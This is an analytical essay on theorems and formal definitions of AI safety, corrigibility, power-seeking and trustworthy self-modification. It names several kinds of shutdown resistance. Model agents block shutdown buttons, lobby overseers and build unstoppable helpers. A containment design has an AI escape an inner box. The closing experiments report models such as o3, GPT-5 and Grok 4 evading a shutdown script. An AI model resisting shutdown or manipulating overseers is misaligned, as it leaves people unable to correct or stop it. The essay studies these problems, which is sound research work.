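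## Theorems about what cannot be proved safe

Some arguments against proving AI safe are themselves proofs, and Wehr's warning applies to them too.

### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the best known of these theorems in 1953. It concerns behavioural properties of programs, such as always outputting an even number. These properties depend only on what a program outputs for each input, if anything, so having fewer than a hundred lines doesn't count. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

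The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the algorithm predicts that it will stop, and stopping if the algorithm predicts that it will run forever. The algorithm would therefore be wrong about this program.

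Now suppose a company sells a checker that can determine whether any program is "safe", where this is some behavioural property. A program that runs forever without producing any output presumably counts as safe. Let U be a program that is unsafe. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, we write a new program, Q:

On any input y, run M on w, ignore the result, and then do whatever U would do with y.

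If M never stops on w, Q never gets past its first step, so it behaves like the silent program and is safe. If M does stop, Q behaves exactly like U and is unsafe. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore solve the halting problem, so the checker can't exist. (If the silent program counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of U.)

The undecidability proof would be the same if "safe" meant "outputs 42 when given 7". It also leaves open whether someone can prove a particular program safe. For example, sorting lists correctly is a non-trivial behavioural property, and there is a short proof that insertion sort has it.

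Omohundro relies on this gap when he replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. Tegmark and Omohundro add that creating a program and its proof together is often better than writing the program first and looking for a proof afterwards.

Programming languages already use this idea. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives the example of type systems, which restrict how people write programs so that a compiler can decide certain properties in advance. A compiler might reject any program containing an instruction to add a number to a name, even if the program would never reach that instruction. This excludes some harmless programs, but programmers can be certain that the remaining ones have the properties the compiler checks. In a language where the number of repetitions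 of every loop is fixed before the loop starts, all programs stop, but nobody can write Ackermann's function.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued from computability theory that nobody could contain a superintelligence. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge pointed out that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, yet we hardly call people unpredictable in principle. Programmers can also make programs more transparent and predictable than people are. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) developed a formalism for traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. Contrary to Alfonseca and colleagues, he found that Rice's theorem does not settle in general whether such traits are decidable.

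Omohundro's reply helps only people who can choose what to build, so it is little help with a large neural network, which developers train instead of designing each part. A programmer who favours proof-carrying code noted that engineers can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but asked how they would prove that its innocent-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. This would be hard even if Rice's theorem were false, because the engineers don't know what to write in the specification.

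### One theorem under two names

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know". A group of people trust it if they all assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has some chance of solving it too. The proof uses a construction like Turing's to show that an accurate, trusted AI which checks programs must fall short of people in at least one case.

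Suppose A is an AI that determines whether programs always stop, and A always finishes its work. Consider this program, G:

Run A on G. If A answers "always stops", run forever. Otherwise, stop.

G can do this because a program can obtain a copy of its own code. If A answered "always stops", G would run forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to conclude that G always stops. They have solved a problem that A cannot solve, so A lacks human-level reasoning.

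The full proof also covers an AI, A, that makes random choices or sometimes never finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that takes as input another program, P, and a complete record, T, of a run of A on P. If T is a valid record that ends with the verdict that P always stops, their program runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it returns 0. If A had any chance, however small, of reaching this verdict about their program, someone could give the program a copy of itself and the record of that run, and its output would then have to differ from itself.

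A time limit doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a program stops as soon as A answers that the program won't stop within a trillion steps, and otherwise runs forever. If A gives this answer early, the program stops early and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore can't give this answer until nearly a trillion steps have passed, whereas a person who trusts A can work out the answer immediately. Developers could train a new version of A to recognise G, but there would be another program like G for the new version.

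The theorem is less alarming if we replace the names with their definitions. A checker that is never wrong can't solve every problem that people can solve by assuming it is never wrong, because the people are reasoning from an assumption that the checker may not have.

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning is also too strict. If a program could imitate a mathematician called Alice perfectly, someone could use it to write a second program that runs forever if Alice would say that it stops, and otherwise stops. If Alice never makes mistakes, she can't say that the second program stops. It therefore does stop, and a colleague who trusts her can say so. Alice would then lack human-level reasoning by this definition. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than AI overall, and they accept that an accurate AI could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

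Panigrahy and Sharan first released the paper in September 2025 under the title *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. The version published in 2026 uses different names for the same definitions.

| Definition | Name in 2025 | Name in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never gives a wrong answer, but may abstain | Safe | Accurate |
| Has some chance of solving any problem that a person can provably solve | AGI | Human-level reasoning |
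| Gives each answer with a probability within 25 percentage points of its chance of being right, or abstains | Calibration-safe | Calibrated |

The shared proofs are almost word-for-word the same. One proof in the published version still says "calibration safe" in two places, though this doesn't affect the argument. But the names make a big difference to how a reader understands the result. By the 2025 definition, an AI that plotted murders would be "safe" if it answered every question about programs correctly, while a kind AI tutor that once got a date wrong would not. "No safe, trusted AGI is possible" sounds like a reason to stop building AGI, whereas "No accurate, trusted system can match people on every provable problem" makes it clearer that the theorem is a result in computer science.

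Panigrahy and Sharan don't explain the change. They write in the published version that accuracy is close to factuality, reliability and, "in some situations, even safety". They also thank anonymous reviewers, whom they did not mention in 2025, so perhaps a reviewer asked for the new names. In both versions they warn that their results don't rule out systems that meet looser definitions.

The published version adds a theorem that is closer to the ordinary meaning of safety, about an AI that checks whether other programs ever enter certain "harmful" states. If the AI is accurate and trusted, it will fail to clear some program that people can prove harmless. The theorem assumes that the AI itself never enters a harmful state, so the limit it establishes is on the AI's ability to inspect other programs.

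### Systems that change themselves

In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues for the much stronger conclusion that no AI can be both genuinely general and persistently certifiable as safe, however good engineering becomes. He represents self-modification by a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged. If the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, then keeping the same safety status after an update is a behavioural property. Rice's theorem therefore makes it undecidable, unless every program has it or none does.

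Gumbau Mezquita infers that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he calls narrow, but this does not follow. Suppose "safe" means always answering with an even number, and each update adds 2 to every answer, except that it changes an answer of 0 to 1. This rule satisfies his conditions, because a program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe, while a program that always answers 0 is safe and becomes unsafe. But if we start with a program that always answers 10, its successors answer 12, 14, 16 and so on. Their behaviour never stops changing, and by induction they are all safe. We can prove this even though no algorithm can predict the rule's effect on every program, because the proof concerns only one starting program.

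He also states that even when we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will be safe after its next update. His own example contradicts this. He counts a program as safe if it answers every input, and after the update the program responds only to the input 0. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so if we know a program is safe now, we also know it will be unsafe afterwards.

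His argument also depends heavily on his definition of generality. A general system can in principle carry out any computation and can modify itself without restriction. By this definition, a small program that endlessly rewrites itself might qualify, whereas an AI that could do every human job but could not alter its own code would be narrow. Anyone who restricts how a system can change itself, in order to prove something about those changes, has therefore given up generality by definition.

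Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his theorem may not apply if designers permit only certain changes. Yudkowsky's proposed AI would be restricted in this way, because it would accept a rewrite only with a proof that the new version keeps the invariant. Rice's theorem implies that such an AI would have to turn down some good rewrites, but not that it would accept a bad one. (Löb's theorem creates a separate difficulty for it.)

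Gumbau Mezquita's idea of verification is also sometimes too narrow. He argues that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour, so the system might misbehave elsewhere. That is a good argument about tests, but the proof about insertion sort uses the program's code, so it covers lists of every length without running the program on any of them.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar mistake about supervision. He argues that only an AGI could adequately supervise an AGI, so each supervisor would need another supervisor, without end. Yet he accepts that the verifier can remain fast if an AI has to supply a proof before it acts. The AI then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That may be a serious limitation, but it doesn't create an endless series of supervisors. He also says that his results do not show that self-modifying systems are in fact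 unsafe.

### Conflicting objectives

Other impossibility theorems concern what an AI should aim for. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on population ethics, which compares futures containing different people or different numbers of people. An objective function, in Eckersley's strict sense, ranks one of any two outcomes as better or both as equally good. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no such ranking can satisfy certain conditions that most people find plausible.

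One of his theorems has four conditions. Suppose that a thousand people each have a welfare of 100 and that lives with a welfare of 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living.

| Change | Condition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the thousand people to 101, and add a huge number of people at 1 | Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse | No worse |
| Put everyone at 2 | If enough people are badly off, equality at a slightly higher level is at least as good | No worse |
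| Raise everyone to 3 | If everyone is equal and better off, things are better | Better |
| Go back to the original thousand people at 100 | Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living | No worse |

The first three changes make the world better than it was at the start, but the last condition rules this out. Any complete ranking must therefore violate at least one condition. Different kinds of fairness conflict in a similar way.

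Eckersley thinks the problem already matters for software that helps allocate money or doctors' time in a health system. Learning the objective from human feedback does not avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare does not avoid it either, because if the population grows enough, the average may hardly affect the ranking. Some philosophers would give up one of the conditions and accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a disputed choice into a machine.

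He proposes uncertain objectives instead. One version lets a system treat two outcomes as incomparable. He proves that, in a cycle of comparisons, it must do this for at least two. In the example, a system that is sure about the first three changes must conclude that the final world is better than the original, so it can't also treat those two worlds as incomparable.

The other version gives each comparison a probability. Since every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of k comparisons, that minimum is 1/k.

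An uncertain system could do nothing, ask a person or choose at random, but Eckersley considers none of these options ideal. A hospital with one bed and two patients still has to act, and its choices may break the conditions anyway. Eckersley accepts this, but thinks a system that chooses among reasonably well-supported actions at least won't systematically favour some objectives over others.

He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others, unless those others are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. This exception may cover most of the cases people worry about. For example, an AI that is unsure whether to make paperclips or staples needs steel for both, and anyone who might switch it off threatens both.

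### Definitions for impossibility theorems

A proof that a system meets a formal definition of "safe" establishes that the system is safe only if every system that meets the definition is safe. For an impossibility theorem, every safe system must meet the definition, because otherwise there might be a safe system that the theorem does not cover. If the theorem is about AGI, its definition of "general" must also include every AGI.

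Panigrahy and Sharan's definitions don't meet these requirements if we read "accurate" as "safe". A system can be safe without always being right, so proving that no AGI is always right would not show that no AGI is safe. Gumbau Mezquita's argument would need every AGI to modify itself without restriction, which is not part of the usual idea of AGI. Arrhenius's theorem is easier to assess because it has four separate conditions. Anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one of them or give up the complete ranking.

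Someone who thinks "safe" is too vague for any theorem therefore can't cite a theorem to show that safe AGI is impossible. They would first have to accept that some exact condition is necessary for safety. Such a condition doesn't fully define safety, but it is still a formalisation that others can dispute.

A critic might answer that we don't need to choose a definition of "safe", because Rice's theorem applies to every non-trivial behavioural property. Whichever definition we choose, no algorithm will recognise all the safe programs. This is a good answer if safety depends only on a program's outputs, but a program can also be unsafe because its timing leaks secrets.

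Engineers can also reason about every definition at once, by proving that a program meets a condition strict enough to imply them all. A critic who reasons this way to show that no general checker exists can hardly object when an engineer does the same to defend one program. The critic can still object that nobody has found such a condition for a useful AGI, which may well be true but is not a theorem.

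## Attempts to define corrigibility and power-seeking

Researchers have also tried to define properties narrower than safety, such as corrigibility, which they would like to build into an AI, and power-seeking, which they fear will appear even if nobody wants it. Much of this work belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason and pursue goals.

### From corrigibility to a shutdown button

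*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) begins with an informal description of a corrigible agent. Such an agent would tolerate correction and shutdown, and would not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It would tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it would preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even while it modified itself or built other systems.

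Soares and colleagues rejected penalising deception as a way to get this behaviour, because the agent would still want to protect its goal and would look for ways to influence the programmers that the penalty didn't cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They also doubted that making the agent uncertain about its goal would be enough. For example, an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would want to find out, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

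They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist in the first place, and started with a shutdown button. They didn't expect anyone to fit such a button to a real AI, but thought it would show the difficulties in miniature. Their agents maximise expected utility, which means that they give every outcome a number and choose the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. Such an agent should meet five conditions:

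1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds successors and helpers only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

This list leaves out the repair of safety measures, and it covers deception only where the button is at stake.

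### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

An agent might expect 10 units of utility if it keeps running and 0 if people shut it down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it, so the agent expects 5 units. Blocking the button would reduce its utility by 1 but keep it running, leaving it with 9 units, so it blocks the button.

A bonus of 10 for shutting down removes this incentive, because the agent then expects 10 if it does nothing. But if the bonus is too large, the agent has an incentive to get people to press the button. In this table, the agent can give up 1 unit to make sure either that nobody presses the button or that somebody does.

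| Bonus for shutting down | Expected utility if it leaves the button alone | If it blocks the button | If it gets someone to press the button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9 | 14 |

Soares and colleagues proved both results in general, and warned that an agent with too large a bonus might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers would shut it down.

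A fixed bonus also stops working when the agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery and now expects 100 units from running, a bonus of 10 won't stop it from blocking the button. A technique called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, developed, therefore recalculates the bonus. Let N be the utility the agent gets from its normal goal, and S the utility it gets from shutting down properly. For each action a that it might take before learning whether anyone has pressed the button,

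bonus(a) = E[N | nobody presses, a] − E[S | someone presses, a],

where E stands for the expected value. If someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus the bonus. On average this comes to E[N | nobody presses, a], because the two terms in S cancel. That is exactly what it expects if nobody presses the button, so it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal merely to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down properly, because by then the bonus is fixed and only S depends on what it does.

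### What the calculations revealed

Now suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. Software that ignores the shutdown button is slightly cheaper to write, so it scores 10.1 on the normal goal, compared with 10 for software that obeys. Let S be 0 for a clean shutdown and −1,000 if the machines keep going. For the software that ignores the button, the bonus is 10.1 − (−1,000) = 1,010.1, so after a press the agent expects −1,000 + 1,010.1 = 10.1. For the software that obeys, it expects only 10. The bonus cancels the penalty, so the agent writes the software that ignores the button.

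Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however large the penalty. Before the shutdown button is pressed, their agent behaves exactly like one that pursues only its normal goal, and such an agent would give up nothing to make its helpers stoppable. The theorem showed that a plain English request for an agent that builds only stoppable helpers and otherwise pursues its normal goal is incomplete. Someone also has to say how much of the normal goal the agent should give up to make its helpers stoppable. "As much as it takes" is a bad answer, because the agent might then spend most of its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

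Another problem appears when the agent bets on a coin. It gets 10 units for heads and nothing for tails, so if it only watches, it expects 5. It could also build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[N | nobody presses] is 10 and the agent prefers to build the arm. It behaves as though arranging to be shut down after bad luck would prevent the bad luck, which violates the third condition. By the same reasoning, an agent that expects people to shut it down after very good news has an incentive to change those people, which violates the second.

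The proof that the agent wouldn't give up anything to change the chance of a press was still correct, but it covered only that kind of manipulation. The arm instead links the press to the coin. The paper found this gap in its own definition because it had a formula for calculating the value of building an arm. A plain-English argument for compensating the agent would probably have sounded convincing despite the gap.

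They reported the failures openly and described the problem in their abstract as "wide-open". They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might deal with the arm, but that the problem with helpers would be harder to fix. They also admitted they had assumed a definition of shutting down. An AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping every crane at once, but it would have to keep running for days to take the building down safely.

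### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claims to have designed an agent that meets all five conditions, and a sixth that requires it to maintain the equipment it needs to shut down. In his simulation, the agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. It gains 2 units for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production, after which it loses 2 units for each petrol car. People press the button after the sixth step unless the agent delays them by building 9 cars instead of 10 and using the savings to lobby. Without an indifference bonus, an agent with enough influence lobbies so often that they never press the button. With Holtman's version of the bonus, the agent did not lobby at all in these runs.

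Holtman blames the earlier problem with successors partly on the 2015 model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it. In his model the function is part of the world, so the agent has a reason to protect it, including the part that makes the agent shut down.

Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly as if it had the normal goal until the button is pressed and the shutdown goal afterwards. His main assumption is that the agent can always keep its reward function intact without giving anything up. The remaining conditions depend largely on engineering and informal argument. Engineers must ensure that the agent would lose by tampering with the button, because the simulated agent pressed or disabled it as soon as this raised production by 1%. He expects advanced agents to prefer helpers that can be stopped, since the agents may want to give these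 helpers new jobs later. But his penalties would not discourage the agent from building an unstoppable helper that makes only petrol engines, because the penalties count only complete cars.

He also imagined a weasel that chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does, and a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if the agent deletes its own bonus. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six. Anyone who wants to prove an agent corrigible therefore has to restrict what the agent's world can contain.

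Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extended the design so that people can keep updating the agent's goals through an input terminal. He proved two safety properties, but said that one of them does not always fully suppress the incentive to manipulate people. That property also depends on a condition about how engineers shield the terminal, which he found "surprisingly difficult to translate back into unambiguous natural language". In a revision of the 2019 paper, Holtman added that he had since found an agent that provably meets all six conditions and still does some lobbying "for other reasons". Proving all six would therefore not have covered everything he wanted from a corrigible agent.

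### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents which meet six conditions will reliably block the shutdown button if they prefer the outcome they expect without a press to the outcome they expect with one. Most of the conditions are familiar from decision theory. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Thornley's theorems also show that two traits that make an agent useful, patience and the ability to discriminate between options, can strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button.

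Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects mainly to the condition that the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tampered with the button. His dog likes to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes could likewise prefer to keep running and still not block the button after being asked to stop. The request would also be evidence that something is about to go badly wrong. Thornley had argued that training an agent to dislike tampering would be difficult. Thorstad replies that such training is necessary only if we already assume the agent cares very little about what people want.

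Thornley's own solution drops the requirement that an agent be able to compare every pair of outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent prefers ten coins to nine if it runs for the same time in both cases, but has no preference between a long run and a short one. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the long run if someone added a coin to it, whereas a POST agent would still have no preference.

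We can apply this to the agent that expects 10 units from running and 0 from being shut down. Suppose blocking the button reduces the agent's total by 1 unit and makes a shutdown less likely, but not impossible. Blocking then leaves the agent with 9 units instead of 10 if it runs for the full time, and −1 instead of 0 if it shuts down early. Blocking is worse for either length of run, so the agent leaves the button alone. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent behave this way, maximising expected utility but ignoring how its actions affect the chance of each length.

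Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. According to Thorstad, the agents scored close to the maximum for both "Neutrality" and "Usefulness". Neutrality is highest when every available run length is equally likely. Usefulness measures how many coins an agent collects compared with the most it could collect in a run of the same length.

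Thorstad points out how much this second definition leaves out. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, a perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and collects 100. Both score perfectly on Usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. People want a competent agent to make time for valuable work, and POST gives this up to remove the incentive to resist shutdown. POST also allows an agent to deceive people about anything that doesn't affect how long it runs.

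### Nayebi's ranked scores

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) describes his design as the first implementable framework for corrigibility. His agent has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It adds these scores with weights so unequal that success at the task can't make up for a safety failure.

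In the simplest version, the agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or turn itself off. It scores +1 for waiting and −1 for either of the others. Nayebi proves that it always waits, which follows almost directly from the scoring. He also proves that it never states a falsehood. However, an agent can manipulate someone by choosing which true things to say, and this score doesn't penalise that.

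A more serious problem is that the agent always gets a perfect score for the off switch. Nayebi counts the switch as working if a person's command to turn off leads to an "agent-off" state. But he defines the agent-off states as all the states that follow when the agent turns itself off or a person tells it to. Every switch therefore works by definition, because the state after the command counts as "off" even if someone has cut the wire and the agent carries on. One could repair this by defining "off" independently, for example as a state in which the agent takes no further actions.

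Nayebi's main theorem is about agents that act over many rounds and learn their scores imperfectly. It gives an upper limit on the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But it assumes that the margin protecting each safety score is larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is greater than the sum of the four safety weights and γ is how much the agent values a reward in the next round compared with one now. The smallest of the four weights, w, belongs to avoiding irreversible effects, and the margin for that score is always less than w. Since M is greater than 4w, we need

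8wγ/(1 − γ) < w, which gives γ < 1/9.

The theorem therefore applies only to agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of a reward now. Larger gaps between the weights don't relax this limit, because they also increase M. An agent would need to value future rewards far more than this to plan a week-long project.

The theorem also assumes that every helper inherits the same five scores, so it does not show that the agent would choose to build stoppable helpers. Nayebi separately proves that an agent can satisfy his version of the shutdown conditions and still do harm on average, or violate them and do good. To show that his agent is beneficial, he has to assume, among other things, that a vigilant person turns it off whenever its next action would make things worse.

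Other researchers have moved more of the problem outside the agent. *The Law of Stop* describes a proposal by Benavoli to make evading shutdown infinitely worse than any failure at the task. This works only if the surrounding equipment can cope when the AI stops. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) drops the third of the 2015 conditions and makes being switched off the AI's main goal. The AI runs inside two boxes, and the inner one is easier to escape from. Once the AI can escape the inner box, it should press its shutdown button before it becomes capable enough to do any damage.

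Conitzer states an informal theorem that people using this method will never create a dangerous AI. He assumes that they have anticipated every dangerous ability, that abilities don't improve in large jumps, that the AI actually pursues shutdown, and that people don't continue regardless after it has shut itself down. The last assumption is about the developers, so no proof about the AI can establish it. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still described designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

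### Power-seeking as a matter of counting

People worry about shutdown buttons because they expect an AI to resist being shut down. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that more resources help with nearly all goals, so most goals would give a superintelligent agent incentives to take resources from people and to resist correction. They did not explain how to count goals to check whether "nearly all" and "most" are accurate.

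In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proposed a way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their model, in which the world has a finite number of states and a reward function gives each state a number. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\*(s) is the total reward from s onwards if the agent follows the best possible plan, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. A state therefore has high power if an agent starting there can do well under many different goals.

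Suppose an agent must choose one of ten end states, one of which is shutdown, and stay there forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can still reach any of the other nine has a power of 9/10, the average of the highest of nine draws. Since each of the ten end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, avoiding shutdown is the best choice nine times in ten.

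Turner and colleagues' theorem holds even if the draws aren't independent. Rotating any ten different rewards through the ten states, one state at a time, gives ten arrangements in which each reward is attached to every state once. The highest reward lands on shutdown in only one of them. More generally, if two actions lead to separate parts of the world, and the possible futures after one include a copy of the futures after the other with the states relabelled, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the action with more futures as favour the other.

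This improves on "nearly all goals" because anyone can check whether a given world has the required symmetry. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only "conjecture" that such agents would gather resources at other people's expense. Thorstad adds that their definition of power covers an agent that is in a good position to save whales or help humanity. He would find money useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. To show that an AI would disempower humanity, one has to argue that its other goals wouldn't hold it back in the same way.

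### Which goals, and which states?

The nine-in-ten result depends on treating the arrangements of rewards as equally likely. If engineers train an agent so that shutdown has the highest reward 99% of the time when they ask for it, the agent will shut down 99% of the time. The theorem remains true because most rearrangements of the agent's rewards would still make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts only on the rewards it has.

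The result also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. We can calculate the effect in the example with ten end states by keeping the nine ordinary end states and changing only the number of states that count as shutdown or Dreamland.

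| Shutdown or Dreamland states | Total end states | How often the agent does best to avoid them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 9 | 18 | 50% |
| 91 | 100 | 9% |

If we take these numbers at face value, engineers could make an AI safe by adding enough states in which it counts sheep. A defender of the theorem would presumably reply that a sensible agent cares little which sheep it counts, so we shouldn't give each of these states an independent reward. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that it undermines the original argument, because if we have to know what an agent cares about before we can count states properly, we can't find out what it will do merely by counting.

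In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to apply the idea to trained agents. They considered every reward function that makes an agent's behaviour optimal in the situations it meets during training, and assumed that the agent is equally likely to learn any of them. In an unfamiliar situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to turns any function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. If there are many such states, many functions favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown.

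Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible. It implies that if an agent has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes but never saw an albino snake in training, it is as likely to steal one as to leave it alone. Trained systems generalise much better than that. They still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and an agent might have had too little practice with shutdown requests. But that would be a reason to study what training teaches, and counting reward functions doesn't help with this.

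Turner himself recognised part of the difficulty. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli noted that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and they extended the theorem to any decision-making method that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing its settings. The extended theorem does not assume that agents always find the best plan, but it is still based on counting settings, so it does not show which settings training is likely to produce.

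### Shutdown tests on real models

A chatbot has no written utility function to which an indifference bonus could be added. Nayebi suggests substitutes for his five scores, such as measuring deference by how likely a language model is to produce a token that ends its output. His proofs would then depend on how well such measurements track deference, which experiments would have to test.

Thorstad describes a direct test of whether models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further problems 88% to 95% of the time.

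This resembles what the theorems about shutdown predict, but the models' behaviour depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated it in three leading models by also explaining that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. If the models had been protecting their ability to earn future reward, this explanation should not have made much difference. It seems more likely that they were trying to finish the task and had not understood that shutting down took priority.

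Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain this way. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still resisted 72% of the time. When Schlatter and colleagues made clear that it should comply even if this interrupted its work, it resisted 67% of the time. The rate fell to 2% only when they told the model that shutting down took priority over every other instruction.

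## Attempts to define trustworthy reasoning

Yudkowsky's self-improving AI would accept a rewrite of itself only with a proof that the new version keeps its goal. To rely on a more capable successor, it would also have to trust proofs it had not yet seen. Researchers have tried to define when such trust makes sense, first for proofs and later for guesses about unproved mathematical statements.

### Löb's theorem

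Let T be a consistent formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Someone who trusts T will accept □φ → φ for any sentence φ, because she thinks that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T itself can almost never prove this:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's methods let us construct L so that T proves it equivalent to □L → φ, or "if T proves L, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

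1. T can reason as follows. If L is provable, then so is □L → φ, because it is equivalent to L. But if L is provable, then □L is provable too, since one can check the proof of L. Putting these together, φ is provable. So T proves □L → □φ.
2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. So T proves □L → φ.
3. This is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. By step 2, it proves φ.

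For example, if φ is "0 = 1", a consistent T can't prove φ, so it can't prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. This conditional amounts to saying that T is consistent, so Gödel's result that T can't prove its own consistency follows from Löb's theorem.

### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that build agents very like themselves, as a tile pattern repeats. Suppose the first agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. Let b be an action the successor might take.

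The first agent can prove that if the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b is safe, it also needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe). By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if T already proves that b is safe. The first agent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action its successor might take is safe. It would then have little reason to build a successor that could find better plans than its own.

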